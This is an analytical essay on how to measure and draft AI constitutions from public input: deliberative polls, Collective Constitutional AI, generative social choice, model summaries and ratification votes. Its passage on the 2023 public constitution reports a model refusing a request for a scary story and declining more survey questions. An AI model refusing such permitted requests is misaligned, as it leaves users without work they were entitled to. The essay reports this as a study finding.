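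The final scores matter as much as the gains. After the weekend, American participants were better informed than before, but still not well informed. Only 37% chose an accurate definition of how chatbots work, and only 24% knew what kind of data language models learn from. They may not need to know about training data to judge whether a chatbot should reveal that it is a machine, so organisers should write quiz questions about what each principle requires. For the political principle, they could ask whether it allows the assistant to tell a user which party best fits the views he has just described. The control group should take the quiz too, since repeating a quiz can itself improve scores.

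It is also possible to take part in a discussion without meeting an opponent. If 90% of people support a principle at the start, the chance that a randomly filled room of ten contains no opponent is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

In more than a third of the rooms, participants would then hear objections only from the briefing and the experts. This problem is likely to be common with AI principles, because so many of them sound agreeable. Organisers can use the first questionnaire to spread opponents across the rooms. Afterwards, they can ask each participant for the best argument against their own position, and have coders who do not know the participant's view judge whether the answer is a real argument or a caricature.

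Transcripts can provide a further check if the organisers plan for it. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyses three events held on Stanford's video platform, including the 2023 forum. The transcripts from Meta's two events did not match the survey questions cleanly, so the researchers could not use them to study why people changed their minds. The third event's transcripts did match, but it had no control group. The researchers therefore could not link the reasons people heard to a change measured against controls at any of the three events. Organisers can avoid the mismatch by having participants discuss one proposal at a time and using the same wording in the agenda and the questionnaire.

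### Bias in the briefing and pressure in the group

Sceptics suspect that deliberators move to where the organisers want them, a reasonable suspicion when a company with an interest in the outcome pays for the event. Meta sponsored the 2023 forum and selected the four countries. After the forum, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact was 4 to 9 points higher in every country. The report attributes this rise to the deliberations but does not compare it with the controls. The share who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot also rose, by 7 to 12 points, so some participants may have warmed to AI because they tried it.

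Organisers usually respond to concerns about slanted briefings by having opposed sides vet the materials. The organisers of the 2025 forum named some of their reviewers, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group. This is more convincing than an anonymous assurance of balance, although some reviewers were not outsiders, since they also sat on the expert panels. The 2023 results offer some evidence that the briefing did not push everyone the same way. Participants were asked whether chatbots should draw on international organisations even when these conflict with local perspectives, and deliberation significantly lowered support in Brazil and significantly raised it in Spain. A slanted briefing would more likely have moved both countries in the same direction, though the briefing could still have limited which options people considered.

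A direct way to test whether the briefing sways people is to have each side write its own version and randomly assign participants to read one. If support after deliberation is 68% with one version and 64% with the other, the choice of author matters little. If it is 75% and 50%, the figures reflect the briefing more than the public's view, and the developer could not safely base a claim on either one alone.

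Discussion may also make people conform, or drive like-minded groups towards more extreme positions. *DeliberationBench* (2026) cites research by Fishkin and colleagues in which deliberative polls significantly reduced polarisation on complex policy questions, but it does not extend this finding to symbolic questions tied to people's identities. Whether a chatbot may store conversations is closer to a policy question, while whether it may mock a religion is perhaps closer to a symbolic one.

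However, opinions do not always converge. In the 2023 forum, the gap between chatbot users and non-users generally narrowed, but among Brazilians the gap between men and women on humanlike chatbots widened from 7 to 14 points. Convergence is not always welcome either. The vTaiwan study measures polarisation as the standard deviation of votes after the event divided by the standard deviation before it. A value below 1 means people have moved closer together, which could be because they were persuaded or because they gave in.

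Random assignment to rooms helps detect this kind of pressure. If 66% of participants support a principle and each room has ten people, support will vary between rooms by chance alone, with a standard deviation of about 15 points. If the actual standard deviation is 25 points, something happened within the rooms, perhaps a forceful speaker or an argument that came up in only some of them. Reading the transcripts can help identify the cause.

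### People who drop out and opinions that fade

Drop-out is probably the most serious weakness of the 2023 forum. The polling company YouGov interviewed about 16,300 people from panels that anyone could join, and about a third were interested in taking part. The organisers randomly assigned them to an invited group or a control group. Only 39% of the invited group attended, while 74% of the controls completed the second questionnaire, so the final groups were not strictly random halves of the same pool.

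In Germany, deliberators and controls already differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals before the event, when chance would produce about two such differences. Chang and colleagues consider the differences small in substance. They weighted the samples by age, gender and education, and describe the results as generalisable to each country's population. But this weighting doesn't correct for any other differences between those who attended and people of the same age, gender and education who didn't.

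The organisers sent the second questionnaire only to invited people who had attended. In future, they could send it to everyone they invited. Suppose that 40% of the invited group attend, and that the group as a whole, absentees included, moves 4 points more than the controls. If the invitation itself changed nobody's mind, the effect on those who attended is

4 / 0.4 = 10 points.

This calculation keeps the protection of random assignment. It does not show what the absentees would have thought if they had come, which limits any claim about the whole public. Paying people well, offering childcare and lending them equipment can reduce the number of absentees.

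Opinions may also fade once people go home. A questionnaire at the end of a weekend measures opinion when the arguments are fresh, and the 2023 forum had no later one. To return to the invented example, suppose that after three months support stands at 60% among deliberators and 53% among controls. The effect of deliberation is then

(60 − 52) − (53 − 51) = 6 points,

so nearly half of the original 11 has gone.

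Defenders of deliberative polls can answer that an opinion can still be well considered even if its holder later forgets the reasons, just as a jury's verdict stands even if the jurors could not reconstruct the evidence a year later. This is a fair defence of using the polls to guide policy, but it is less useful to a developer who claims that people endorse a principle, because endorsement has to last. The study should therefore include a follow-up after several months, in which researchers ask people who returned to their original opinion whether they had forgotten an argument or heard a better one.

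### When a chatbot informs or moderates

AI could make deliberation much cheaper. A chatbot can explain a principle to thousands of people and answer each person's questions. Carnegie Endowment (2026) claims that AI tools for combining contributions let assemblies involve tens of thousands of participants while keeping the structure of small groups. However, adding participants does not correct a slanted briefing or make up for the absence of people who never take part.

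*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports a trial of using AI to prepare people for a group discussion. It compared participants who reflected on a policy with an AI guide, participants who used a static version without the guide, and a control group. Between the first and last questionnaires, opinions shifted by an average of 0.73 with the AI guide, 0.76 in the static condition and 0.79 in the control group, and these differences were not significant. During the discussion, people who had used the AI guide changed their opinions slightly less than the controls did. The researchers infer that the guide had caused some of their opinion change to happen before the discussion.

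On these figures, the AI guide did not make people change their views more, and the direction of change did not differ between conditions. This is mildly reassuring for anyone worried that the guide might steer people. But with the guide, some of the change took place in a private conversation with a machine, before participants had heard from one another, and the researchers acknowledge that this change could reflect either better thinking or unwanted influence. The finding also covers only one tool, and a chatbot that argues more forcefully might have different effects.

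Automated moderation is less worrying when the software only manages speaking turns, as it did in the 2023 forum. But every group there used the same software, so the results can't be used to tell whether people would have reached different conclusions with human moderators. The risk of swaying people is higher when a model decides which arguments to summarise or which question to ask next, and higher still when it writes the group's conclusions.

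A chatbot tutor also makes it harder to guard against bias. Reviewers with opposing views usually approve a printed briefing line by line, but a chatbot gives each participant a different explanation. The reviewers would instead have to read a random sample of the conversations and look for patterns, such as an objection that the chatbot mentions only when someone asks. The developer has a further conflict of interest if its own model explains principles that the developer hopes people will accept, especially if the model has been trained on them.

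The organisers can measure the chatbot's influence directly by giving it to a random half of the sample, giving the other half a vetted printed briefing, and having both halves hold the same discussions. They should compare final levels of support as well as the size of the change, because changes of equal size can go in opposite directions. For example, the printed briefing might lower support for the political principle by 8 points while the chatbot raises it by 8.

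## Checking that the draft says what participants said

Deliberation leaves organisers with hundreds or thousands of remarks, while a constitution has room for perhaps a few dozen principles. The model or person who condenses the remarks has many chances to change what participants meant. The public may still like the resulting draft, so its popularity doesn't show that the principles came from them. A developer who says they did can check this before anyone votes on the text.

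### Where meaning gets lost

The five contributions below come from an invented discussion of how an assistant should handle politics. Each loses something at a different stage of drafting.

| Stage | What the participant wrote | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | "Mention the small parties too, not just the big ones." | It arrives late, few people vote on it, and it misses the cut. |
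| Clustering | "Don't tell my mother how to vote, she believes anything on a screen." | The software files it with remarks about older users, and it ends up supporting a principle about patience. |
| Merging | "Give both sides, but tell me if one of them is making things up." | The drafter combines it with nine statements that ask only for both sides, and the second half disappears. |
| Generalising | "Don't say who I should pick for the school board." | It becomes "The assistant stays neutral on political matters", which could also cover plain facts, such as who won. |
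| Smoothing of disagreement | "If I ask for its opinion, I want one. I'm an adult." | It becomes "The assistant respects users' different expectations about political opinions", which people who want no opinions could also accept. |

Selection can remove even a unanimous statement. Suppose that four people from each of two opinion groups vote on the remark about small parties, and all eight agree. Polis estimates the probability of agreement in each group as (4 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 0.83. The product is 0.69, below the cut-off of 0.723 that Huang and colleagues used. Excluding the statement is reasonable because eight votes are weak evidence, but the idea is then missing only because so few people saw it.

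*How Can AI Be Used to Inform Policymaking?* (Turan and McKenzie, 2024) describes a merging error in an analysis of a series of Taiwanese workshops about AI. The analysis used Talk to the City, a tool in which a language model extracts claims from transcripts and groups similar ones. One speaker asked whether smart wheelchairs would reduce patients' trips to hospital. Another asked whether technology would reduce the number of people who accompany patients there. The model merged these questions into the claim that caregivers might visit the hospital less often.

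Disagreement that the draft has smoothed over is harder to notice, because the resulting sentence reads well and offends nobody. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) warns that people's preference for validation and avoiding conflict can work against fair deliberation, and calls for ways to represent different views "without collapsing them into false consensus".

### Collective Constitutional AI

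In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 US adults to help pick rules for a chatbot. The researchers believed the resulting model was the first language model trained on principles from such a public process. They published enough of their working for outsiders to trace many of the principles to their sources.

Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each of the statements collected on Polis. The software placed participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who voted alike close together, and then divided the map into opinion groups. The published diagram gives the two groups 708 and 386 members, a total of 1,094, which is more than the 1,002 participants in the paper.

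Participants voted with little preparation, so their votes are closer to raw opinion than to considered opinion. They were given a page of instructions explaining that their votes would help shape a chatbot's rules, and they could open a list of frequently asked questions. They received no briefing with arguments for and against, and had no discussion. Huang and colleagues later suggested that discussion and examples of how a model behaves would have improved the process.

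The researchers wrote 21 seed statements to start the process. Participants contributed another 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant statements, which left 275. Some of these decisions removed substantive opinions. The moderators rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. That was true, but the statement was also an opinion about how an AI system should behave, and the public had not rejected it.

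Two people separated the remaining statements into distinct ideas. The researchers then kept the statements with the most group-aware consensus, and three people merged those that overlapped. They resolved their differences by consensus, then reworded each statement as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that". The final constitution had 75 principles, and about half of its ideas overlapped with the 58 principles that Anthropic had written. Four of the researchers carried out this stage by hand, so no model drafted the text. The paper reports no vote on the final wording.

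Some of the changes matter for the invented principle on contested political questions. One statement had asked for "balanced information that reflects both sides of the political spectrum", and another for all sides of "a question or political disagreement". The researchers merged them with a third into a principle that asks for information reflecting "all sides of a situation" and no longer mentions politics. Fitting statements to the template also changed their meaning. "AI should never control humans" and two similar statements became an instruction to choose the response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans". The participants had asked for a ban, but under this principle a controlling answer can still be chosen if the other answer is more controlling. Some change of this kind was unavoidable because the training method needs a way to choose between two answers.

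The final list, in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, also contains ideas that the researchers supplied. At least nine of the 75 principles repeat or absorb a seed statement, and five of those seeds drew on Anthropic's own constitution. One principle, "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive", appears word for word in both constitutions. Huang and colleagues thought the 21 seeds, out of 275 statements, were unlikely to have made a material difference. Participants did vote for these principles, and moderators may have removed some participants' versions of the same ideas as duplicates. Even so, part of the overlap between the two constitutions comes from the seeds. Two other seeds, one putting the common good first and the other individual liberty, are the paper's examples of conflicting "public statements" that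 failed to win consensus.

To see what difference the text made, the researchers trained two models the same way, one on the public constitution and one on Anthropic's. The models scored almost the same on tests of language understanding (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test. Human ratings showed no significant difference in helpfulness and a small, barely significant difference in harmlessness that appears to favour Anthropic's constitution. On questions from opinion surveys, the public model's answers were two to three points less representative of Americans across the whole political spectrum. The researchers think this is because it declined to answer more often.

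These results show that changing the constitution changed the model, but the researchers had no direct measure of whether the model followed its principles. They also did not ask participants whether it behaved as the participants had intended. For example, one principle favours the "least scary" response, and the model refused when the researchers asked for a very scary story about death. Whoever proposed that principle may have wanted the AI itself not to be frightening, without meaning to rule out scary stories.

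Anthropic's current constitution is a different text. Newer drafting methods, such as the one by Bell and colleagues, use models for much of the splitting and summarising that people did by hand in 2023. This saves a lot of work, but all the losses described above can still happen, and they are harder to find unless someone records which statements went into each principle.

### A guarantee of representation, and its conditions

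Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, prove that a drafting method can guarantee that no large group of participants is ignored, provided that a language model does two jobs perfectly. It must write the statement that a given set of people would rate highest, and it must predict how any participant would rate any statement, including one the participant has never seen.

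Suppose 100 people have written down their opinions and the organisers want five statements to represent them. Each statement should then represent 20 people.

1. The model writes the statement that maximises the 20th-highest rating among the people who are left. This makes the least enthusiastic of its 20 best supporters as satisfied as possible.
2. The procedure assigns the statement to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings for it and sets them aside.
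3. It repeats both steps with the remaining people until there are five statements.

If a group of at least 20 people would all rate some possible statement 5 or higher on a scale from 0 to 6, the guarantee, called balanced justified representation, is that at least one of them will get a statement he rates 5 or higher. The same holds for any other rating level. Until the procedure sets aside the first member of the group, everyone in it is still available, so the model could write a statement they would all rate 5 or higher. It chooses another only if that one does at least as well with its own 20 supporters. The first member set aside is one of those supporters, so he also rates the chosen statement 5 or higher. The guarantee covers only one member of the group, but it applies to every group of at least that size and every statement anyone could write.

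The proof fails if the model does not think of the right statement or misjudges who would like it. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, a follow-up with the same main title, calculate how much of the guarantee survives such errors. A group can then be sure of representation only if it is larger than usual by a factor of

1 / (γμ),

and its members may have to accept a statement that they rate up to

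2β + δ

points lower than the one they could have agreed on. Here β is the largest error in any predicted rating, and δ is the number of points by which people may like a new statement less than the model was asked to achieve. The share of the best possible support that the new statement wins is γ, and μ allows for the model's habit of writing less than the permitted length. As an invented example, let β = 1, δ = 0, γ = 0.8 and μ = 1. The group now needs 25 members instead of 20, and the possible shortfall is two points. Boehmer and colleagues also prove that no method could do better against the rating errors.

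The available measurements of error are the wrong kind for these formulas. Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale, and put pairs of ratings in the right order 86.7% of the time. But β is the largest error for any person and any statement, and an average is a poor guide to that. Fish and colleagues also had to evaluate the model's writing mostly with the model's own predictions, because participants never saw the statements it wrote from their answers.

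The method did well with people whose answers it had not used. In August 2024, the researchers surveyed 100 US residents about abortion and produced five statements, three of them clearly in favour of legal abortion and one clearly against. Another 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible. Of the 100, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The figure was 78 for five statements that GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt containing all the survey answers. The advantage is small, and both figures are inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to match people to statements and to measure the results. But the participants did not rate everything highly, since their average rating across all ten statements was only 2.74 out of 6.

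Boehmer and colleagues tested their version on drug reviews and on suggestions from a Polis discussion in Bowling Green, Kentucky. It beat four simpler methods, averaging 3.54 out of 6 in Bowling Green against 3.06 for the best of the others. However, the scores came from GPT-4o rather than participants. GPT-4o used a different prompt for scoring than for drafting, and the two prompts' predictions correlated only weakly.

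The five statements on abortion also contradict one another, which is appropriate in a description of public opinion but not in a constitution, because an assistant cannot follow five opposed rules at once. The method is probably more useful for showing which views a draft should take into account than for writing the draft. Fish and colleagues also propose a safeguard that does not rely on the model. Participants vote on one another's statements alongside the model's, and organisers accept the model's set only if the votes reveal no large group that a participant's statement would have represented better.

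### How faithfully models summarise public input

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) is one of the larger tests of model summaries. The researchers put each of ten questions on technology, social media and public policy to 300 people in the United States, and had five language models summarise the answers. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on one of the questions, then rated a summary on criteria including how well it represented that opinion. General-purpose models rated summaries under the same instructions, but the correlation between their ratings and people's never exceeded 0.4. The researchers therefore trained a small model on the human ratings. Its ratings had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's, and the researchers used it to evaluate 18 summarising models.

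The summaries consistently under-represented minority views, and the order in which a model received the opinions affected the result. The comparison of the 18 models depends on a scorer that agrees only moderately with people, so the exact size of the problem is uncertain. Even so, the under-representation is worrying for a constitution, because a view held by one participant in ten may be the strongest objection to a principle, and if the draft omits it, the people who vote on the text may never learn of it. The low correlations are also a reason not to let a language model certify that a draft is faithful.

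A summary can get every participant's position right and still misdescribe the debate. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 public comments on a US rule about which foods shops must stock if they accept food assistance benefits. All four told supporters from opponents with average accuracy between 92.7% and 95.6%, but they organised the arguments very differently. One model found 137 themes on average and another found 237, and the choice of model made more difference than the wording of the prompt. The researchers compared exact labels, so some of the variation was only in vocabulary.

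When Najera and colleagues gave the models a fixed list of 17 categories, the models' deepest disagreements disappeared. They argue that the list suppressed these disagreements without resolving them. A developer who gives every drafting model the same headings could get similar drafts for the same reason, so the similarity is not evidence that the drafts are faithful to what participants said.

### Five checks on a draft

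The first check is to trace every clause to its sources. Organisers record the contributions behind each clause, the votes on them, and each change of wording, including which person or model made it. If a clause has no source, they say who added it. A model can suggest the links, but a person has to read the contributions, because a model may cite one that merely sounds similar. A record of this kind made it possible to find the missing politics and the recycled seeds in the 2023 constitution.

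Contributors can also judge for themselves whether a clause states their view. Turan and McKenzie asked 12 people in Michigan, ten of whom had been in prison, to review claims that a model had extracted from their own interviews. The participants flagged 26 of the 529 claims, or 4.9%. Seven of these were inaccurate summaries, and the rest were duplicates, claims under the wrong topic, or other requests for removal. The share flagged ranged from zero for half the participants to 13.5% for one. Contributors would probably flag merged principles more often, since these claims stayed close to what a single person had said.

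This kind of review finds errors in what the draft contains but can easily miss what it leaves out. One of the Michigan participants could not find housing after her release and moved into an abandoned house because she felt safer there than on the streets. She repaired it over several years, and the owner eventually signed it over to her. The model reduced such accounts to a need for better access to housing, and no version of the report quoted her story in support. She could have approved every claim on her list without noticing that her story was missing. Organisers should therefore also ask contributors what they said that the draft leaves out. They can also include a few deliberately altered clauses to find out whether contributors are reading closely or approving whatever they see.

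Blind matching tests whether a clause still recognisably resembles its sources. A reader who took no part in the drafting sees a clause and five contributions on the same topic, and picks the one contribution that was a source for it. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, or about 8 times in 40 clauses. If readers match 30 of the 40 correctly, most of the draft has stayed close to its sources. The other ten clauses need another look, because some will have drifted from their sources and others will be too vague to match with anything. The 2023 constitution includes "Choose the response that is most acceptable", which would fit almost any contribution. Readers may also match a clause correctly just because it shares a striking word with its source, so organisers should also ask them whether the person who wrote the contribution would be satisfied with the clause.

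To find views missing from the draft, organisers have to start from the contributions. They draw a random sample, and two readers independently decide whether any clause expresses each contribution. If none does, the readers note whether the view was voted down, was off topic, or was left out by mistake. Only the last is a drafting error. If the readers find no such errors among 200 contributions, the true share is probably below 3/200, or 1.5% (an approximate 95% limit). The organisers should also report the result for each opinion group. In an invented example, the draft mistakenly leaves out 6% of the contributions from a group that wrote four-fifths of them, and 24% of those from the other group. Reporting only the overall figure, just under 10%, would hide the smaller group's much higher rate.

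Finally, organisers can have several models draft independently from the same contributions, with each model receiving them in a different random order. A clause that appears in every draft is less likely to be one model's invention, so organisers should first trace the clauses that appear in only one. The models can still all miss the same ideas. When Najera and colleagues asked a person to label 40 of the comments and then revise the labels after seeing the models' versions, the revisions often introduced ideas that none of the four models had found. A person who has read the contributions but not yet seen the models' drafts should therefore write at least one of the drafts.

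## Putting the finished text to a vote

Most people may still reject a draft that faithfully reflects what participants said, because nobody has yet judged its clauses together. The next step is therefore a ratification vote, in which people who did not help produce the finished text vote on it. One of the best-documented examples is the process that Konya and colleagues ran three times in 2023, as part of an OpenAI programme on democratic input to AI. They produced guidelines for assistants on medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts.

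### From the first dialogue to the final vote

The process uses Remesh, a commercial platform for large written discussions, and Konya works for the company. A moderator sends everyone a message, a poll or an open question. After an open question, each participant types an answer, reads some of the other answers, and votes on whether he agrees with them or which of two he prefers. The researchers call this a collective dialogue. Each run had five steps:

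1. Between 250 and 300 US adults learned about the topic, compared experiences, weighed trade-offs and wrote down what they wanted the assistant to do.
2. Software ranked the answers by bridging support, and GPT-4 turned the highest-ranked ones into clauses. The team then chose 7 to 15 of the 30 to 40 clauses by hand.
3. Experts whom the team knew personally, such as doctors and UN staff, suggested corrections and pointed out gaps.
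4. A second group of 250 to 300 people read the draft, raised concerns and gave reasons for and against it. The team revised the text and collected the most widely shared reasons into a short statement.
5. A new sample of 1,000 people voted on each clause and on the whole text.

A run took about two weeks. Recruiting participants cost $12,000 for medical advice and about $9,600 for each of the other topics, or $6 to $8 per person.

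To help the team choose clauses in the second step, the software gave each clause a justification score. It found the participant's answer that best supported the clause, and GPT-4 rated how strongly that answer implied the clause, from 0 to 1. The software then multiplied this rating by the answer's bridging support. In the published example, a rating of 0.8 and bridging support of 0.6 give a score of 0.48. The score helps show where a clause came from, but no participant had seen the clause when it was scored.

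The organisers' ideas could enter the text at several points. For example, the drafting prompt gave GPT-4 two example clauses, including an instruction to help users engage with politics "rather than persuading them towards a particular viewpoint". Any similar clause in a draft may have come from the prompt. The experts' influence is easier to measure because the public voted on the result. At the doctors' suggestion, the team added a clause that ranks medical sources, from the guidelines of medical societies down to a single doctor's opinion. It won 64% support, almost the lowest in the medical guidelines.

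The 2023 process set no minimum level of support for a clause. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024), a later study on mental health, kept only items with more than 75% overall support and 66% bridging support, thresholds it calls "somewhat arbitrary". Only four or five of the eleven medical clauses from 2023 would have met the 75% threshold.

### How the platform fills in missing votes

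If 300 people each answer a question, there are 90,000 possible votes on the answers. With 600 people, there are 360,000. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) describes this growth as quadratic. Nobody has time to vote on every answer, so the platform collects a small share of the votes and predicts the rest. In the 2024 study, about 300 people wrote more than 1,000 statements, and about ten people voted on each, so roughly 97% of the votes behind the ranking were predictions.

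Konya, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment*, developed a method that combines the text of the answers with patterns in the voting. A language model turns each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for answers of similar meaning. The software also learns a list of numbers for each participant from the votes he has cast. In a simplified version of the method, the estimated probability that participant i agrees with answer j is

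σ(uᵢ · Wᵀeⱼ),

where uᵢ is the participant's list and eⱼ is the answer's. The weights W, learned from everyone's votes, make the two lists comparable, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a participant has agreed that an assistant should cite health agencies and disagreed that it should avoid the subject of vaccines. The software will probably predict that he agrees with an answer recommending official sources, because it resembles one he liked and because people who vote as he does tended to like it.

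Such predictions can be right about most individuals but wrong about overall approval. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which software predicts 75% of the missing votes correctly but puts a proposal's approval at 40% instead of 80%. The paper also tests several methods, including a version of the one above, on data from 14 consultations. No method gave statistically plausible approval rates for as many as 95% of the statements in any consultation. In the three consultations with demographic data, even the best method misjudged approval in the worst-affected group by an average of about 22 points. Some of that error may be noise, because two of the three had only about six real votes per statement.

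Errors of this kind are a particular problem for bridging support, which depends entirely on the least supportive group. Lequeu and colleagues describe two groups with opposite views on two proposals. If software predicts 50% support from both groups for both proposals, it treats the groups equally but hides their disagreement. There is also no established way to calculate a margin of error for totals that include predicted votes, which *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) lists as an unsolved problem.

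A final vote avoids the problem if people answer every question themselves, as they did in the 2024 study. But it cannot restore an answer that poor predictions pushed down the ranking before the answers went to GPT-4. A developer can use predicted votes to decide what to read first, but should count only real votes as support.

### What the 2023 votes show

The table gives the results Konya and colleagues report for their three texts. They calculated bridging support across groups defined by age, gender, religion, race, education and political party.

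| Guidelines | Overall support | Bridging support | Least supportive groups | Support for single clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 75% | 70% | Women, Black participants, non-religious people, people with no education beyond high school | 63–81% |
| Wars and conflicts | 81% | 75% | Religious people who are not Christian | 76–94% |
| Vaccines | 78% | 72% | Republicans | 64–95% |

Two clauses resemble the invented principle on contested political questions. One requires the assistant to present varying viewpoints on a war and not take sides, and 84% supported it. The other requires it to offer evidence from different perspectives when there is no medical consensus on a vaccine, without claiming a definitive answer, and 64% supported it. The clauses also differ in wording, but the gap suggests that people who accept neutrality on one contested subject may not accept it on another,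 which a vote on a general principle would not reveal.

The voters deliberated less than the researchers' phrase for their aim, "informed public will", might suggest. According to the outline in the paper's appendix, they received background on the topic, the final text, and the statement of reasons for and against it, then answered the questions. The outline has no discussion step at this stage, so voters could read other people's reasons but could not question or answer them. Their votes therefore fall somewhere between raw and considered opinion.

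The statement of reasons may also have left out serious objections. The team selected reasons that many participants agreed with, so an objection that mattered greatly to a small group was less likely to reach the voters. Voters also learned how the guidelines had been developed, and some may have approved of the text because they liked the process. The results show that most participants found the guidelines acceptable, but the organisers did not offer a rival text, and participants might have preferred one.

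The participants' enthusiasm for AI is a more measurable problem. In the medical vote, support was 87% among people more excited than concerned about AI, 78% among those equally excited and concerned, and 54% among those more concerned than excited. These groups made up 31%, 43% and 26% of the sample, but 10%, 36% and 52% of Americans in a 2023 Pew survey. With the Pew proportions, overall support would be

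(10 × 87 + 36 × 78 + 52 × 54) / 98 ≈ 66%,

instead of 75%. (The divisor is 98 because 2% of the Pew sample fell into none of the groups.) Konya and colleagues themselves warn that true support could be up to ten points lower than they measured. The calculation assumes that attitude to AI is the only difference that needs correcting, which is unlikely. The choice of groups mattered as well. If the researchers had included attitude to AI among them, bridging support for the medical guidelines would have been 54%, not 70%. They did include it in the 2024 study.

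### Why support rose during the vote

Support for the whole text was always higher after people had rated its clauses than before. In their outline of the final vote, Konya and colleagues put the question about the whole text after the clauses, so the headline figures probably reflect the higher level of support.

The researchers treat the rise as basic evidence that participants had deliberated. On this reading, people only skimmed the dozen clauses at first, and rating each one made them read it properly. But the rise may instead reflect agreement carried over from the individual clauses. Someone who has just approved eleven clauses may feel inconsistent rejecting the whole text, and acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, can raise approval at every step.

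A small result from the 2024 study supports the first reading. Experts said whether they supported each proposed rule, then assessed whether it would help achieve a set of aims, and then rated its importance. Their initial support had a weak negative correlation (−0.17 on average) with how well the rule helped distinguish good chatbot answers from bad ones. Their later importance ratings had a weak positive correlation (0.29). Working through the consequences may have improved their judgement. However, asking whether experts support a rule is different from asking how important it is, and only seven experts took part.

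An experiment could separate the two readings. Organisers would randomly assign new voters to four groups and ask each person about the whole text only once:

- The first group reads the text and votes.
- The second rates every clause before voting, as in 2023.
- The third answers a factual question about what each clause requires, without saying whether it agrees, and then votes.
- The fourth rates the same number of agreeable statements on an unrelated subject, then reads the text and votes.

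If support is equally high in the second and third groups, and higher in both than in the first, careful reading probably explains the rise. If the fourth group matches the second instead, a habit of saying yes is the likelier explanation. A wish to be consistent about these particular clauses would not show up in the fourth group's results, but it should raise support in the second group above that in the third. At support of about 78%, each group needs roughly 1,080 people for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. At the recruitment costs of the 2023 runs, the four groups would cost about $26,000 to $35,000 in total.

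### What ratings of single principles can miss

Even a careful vote on every clause does not test whether the clauses together make a good constitution. The clearest evidence comes from a comparison by Bell and colleagues, in which people rated the principles of two constitutions about equally but clearly preferred one when they saw both whole. They preferred the constitution produced by the researchers' own method, Grounded Constitutional AI, to the one produced by Inverse Constitutional AI, which infers principles from people's choices alone.

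Half of the grounded principles come from the reasons people gave for preferring one answer to another. A model tests each of these by using it to predict people's choices, and the principle's score is

correct predictions / (comparisons where it is relevant + 9).

The added 9 lowers the scores of principles that rarely apply. A principle that is right in 90 of 100 relevant comparisons scores 0.83, while one that is right in all nine relevant comparisons scores 0.5. A rule about a rare but serious danger would therefore score poorly, which is one reason the other half comes from people's general statements about AI. Bell and colleagues warn that their selection scores should not "be interpreted as valid expressions of support from stakeholders". The same caution applies to the justification scores in the 2023 process.

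The two surveys behind the comparison were small and included no briefing or discussion. In the first, each person rated three principles from each constitution. The inverse principles had slightly higher averages for personal agreement (4.57 against 4.44 out of 5), suitability for governing AI, and all seven measures of quality. The differences in agreement and suitability were not significant. According to the paper's text, six of the seven differences in quality were not significant either, but in its table the confidence intervals exclude zero for two of the seven, fairness and resistance to distortion.

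In the second survey, 80% of 51 people chose the grounded constitution for their own use, with a margin of error of about 11 points. For governing AI in the United States, 40 people chose it and 10 chose the alternative, with one tie.

The participants' explanations suggest why. They mentioned factual accuracy most often, though the accuracy principle had ranked only tenth of 20 when people rated principles one at a time. The inverse constitution mentions neither accuracy nor harm, and this omission seems to have affected the model's behaviour too. The researchers trained a model on each constitution and gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke bad answers. By their own coding, the inverse model made harmful or violent suggestions in 37% of its answers and the grounded model in 11%.

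### Choosing what goes on the ballot

A ballot should ask about both the single clauses and the whole text. Majorities for the clauses do not guarantee a good constitution, and a majority for the whole can hide an unpopular clause. The medical guidelines won 75% support, but only 63% supported the clause that forbids diagnosis and treatment advice in reply to general medical questions. If the same people answered both questions, at least

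75 − 63 = 12%

of them supported the guidelines without supporting that clause. Organisers should ask half the voters about the whole text first, because the order may change the answer. They should also ask what is missing.

Rating every principle in a long constitution would exhaust voters. If it has 75 principles, each of 1,000 voters can rate a random 15, which gives about 200 votes per principle and a margin of error of about six points at 75% support. Because the principles are assigned at random, missing votes don't need to be predicted. But a subgroup of 100 people would cast only about 20 votes per principle, with a margin of about 19 points, so measuring bridging support for single principles requires a much larger sample.

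The ballot should include serious alternatives to the drafted text, and voters should rank all the options. Counting only first choices can make a widely acceptable rule look unpopular. For example, voters might rank three rules for political questions: set out the positions without recommending one, decline to answer, or give an opinion and label it as one.

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
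|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Decline | Set out positions | Give opinion |
| 35% | Give opinion | Set out positions | Decline |
| 15% | Set out positions | Decline | Give opinion |
| 10% | Set out positions | Give opinion | Decline |

Setting out the positions has the fewest first choices, 25%, but it beats declining by 60% to 40% and giving an opinion by 65% to 35%. A developer who published only the first choices would conclude that the public had rejected the rule. In the 2024 study, Konya and colleagues turned rankings into scores. With three options, a first choice gets one point, a second gets half a point and a third gets none. On that scale, setting out positions scores 0.63, declining 0.48 and giving an opinion 0.40. Their voters, however, ranked items within one text. Those rankings show which items matter most to people, but not whether they would prefer another text.

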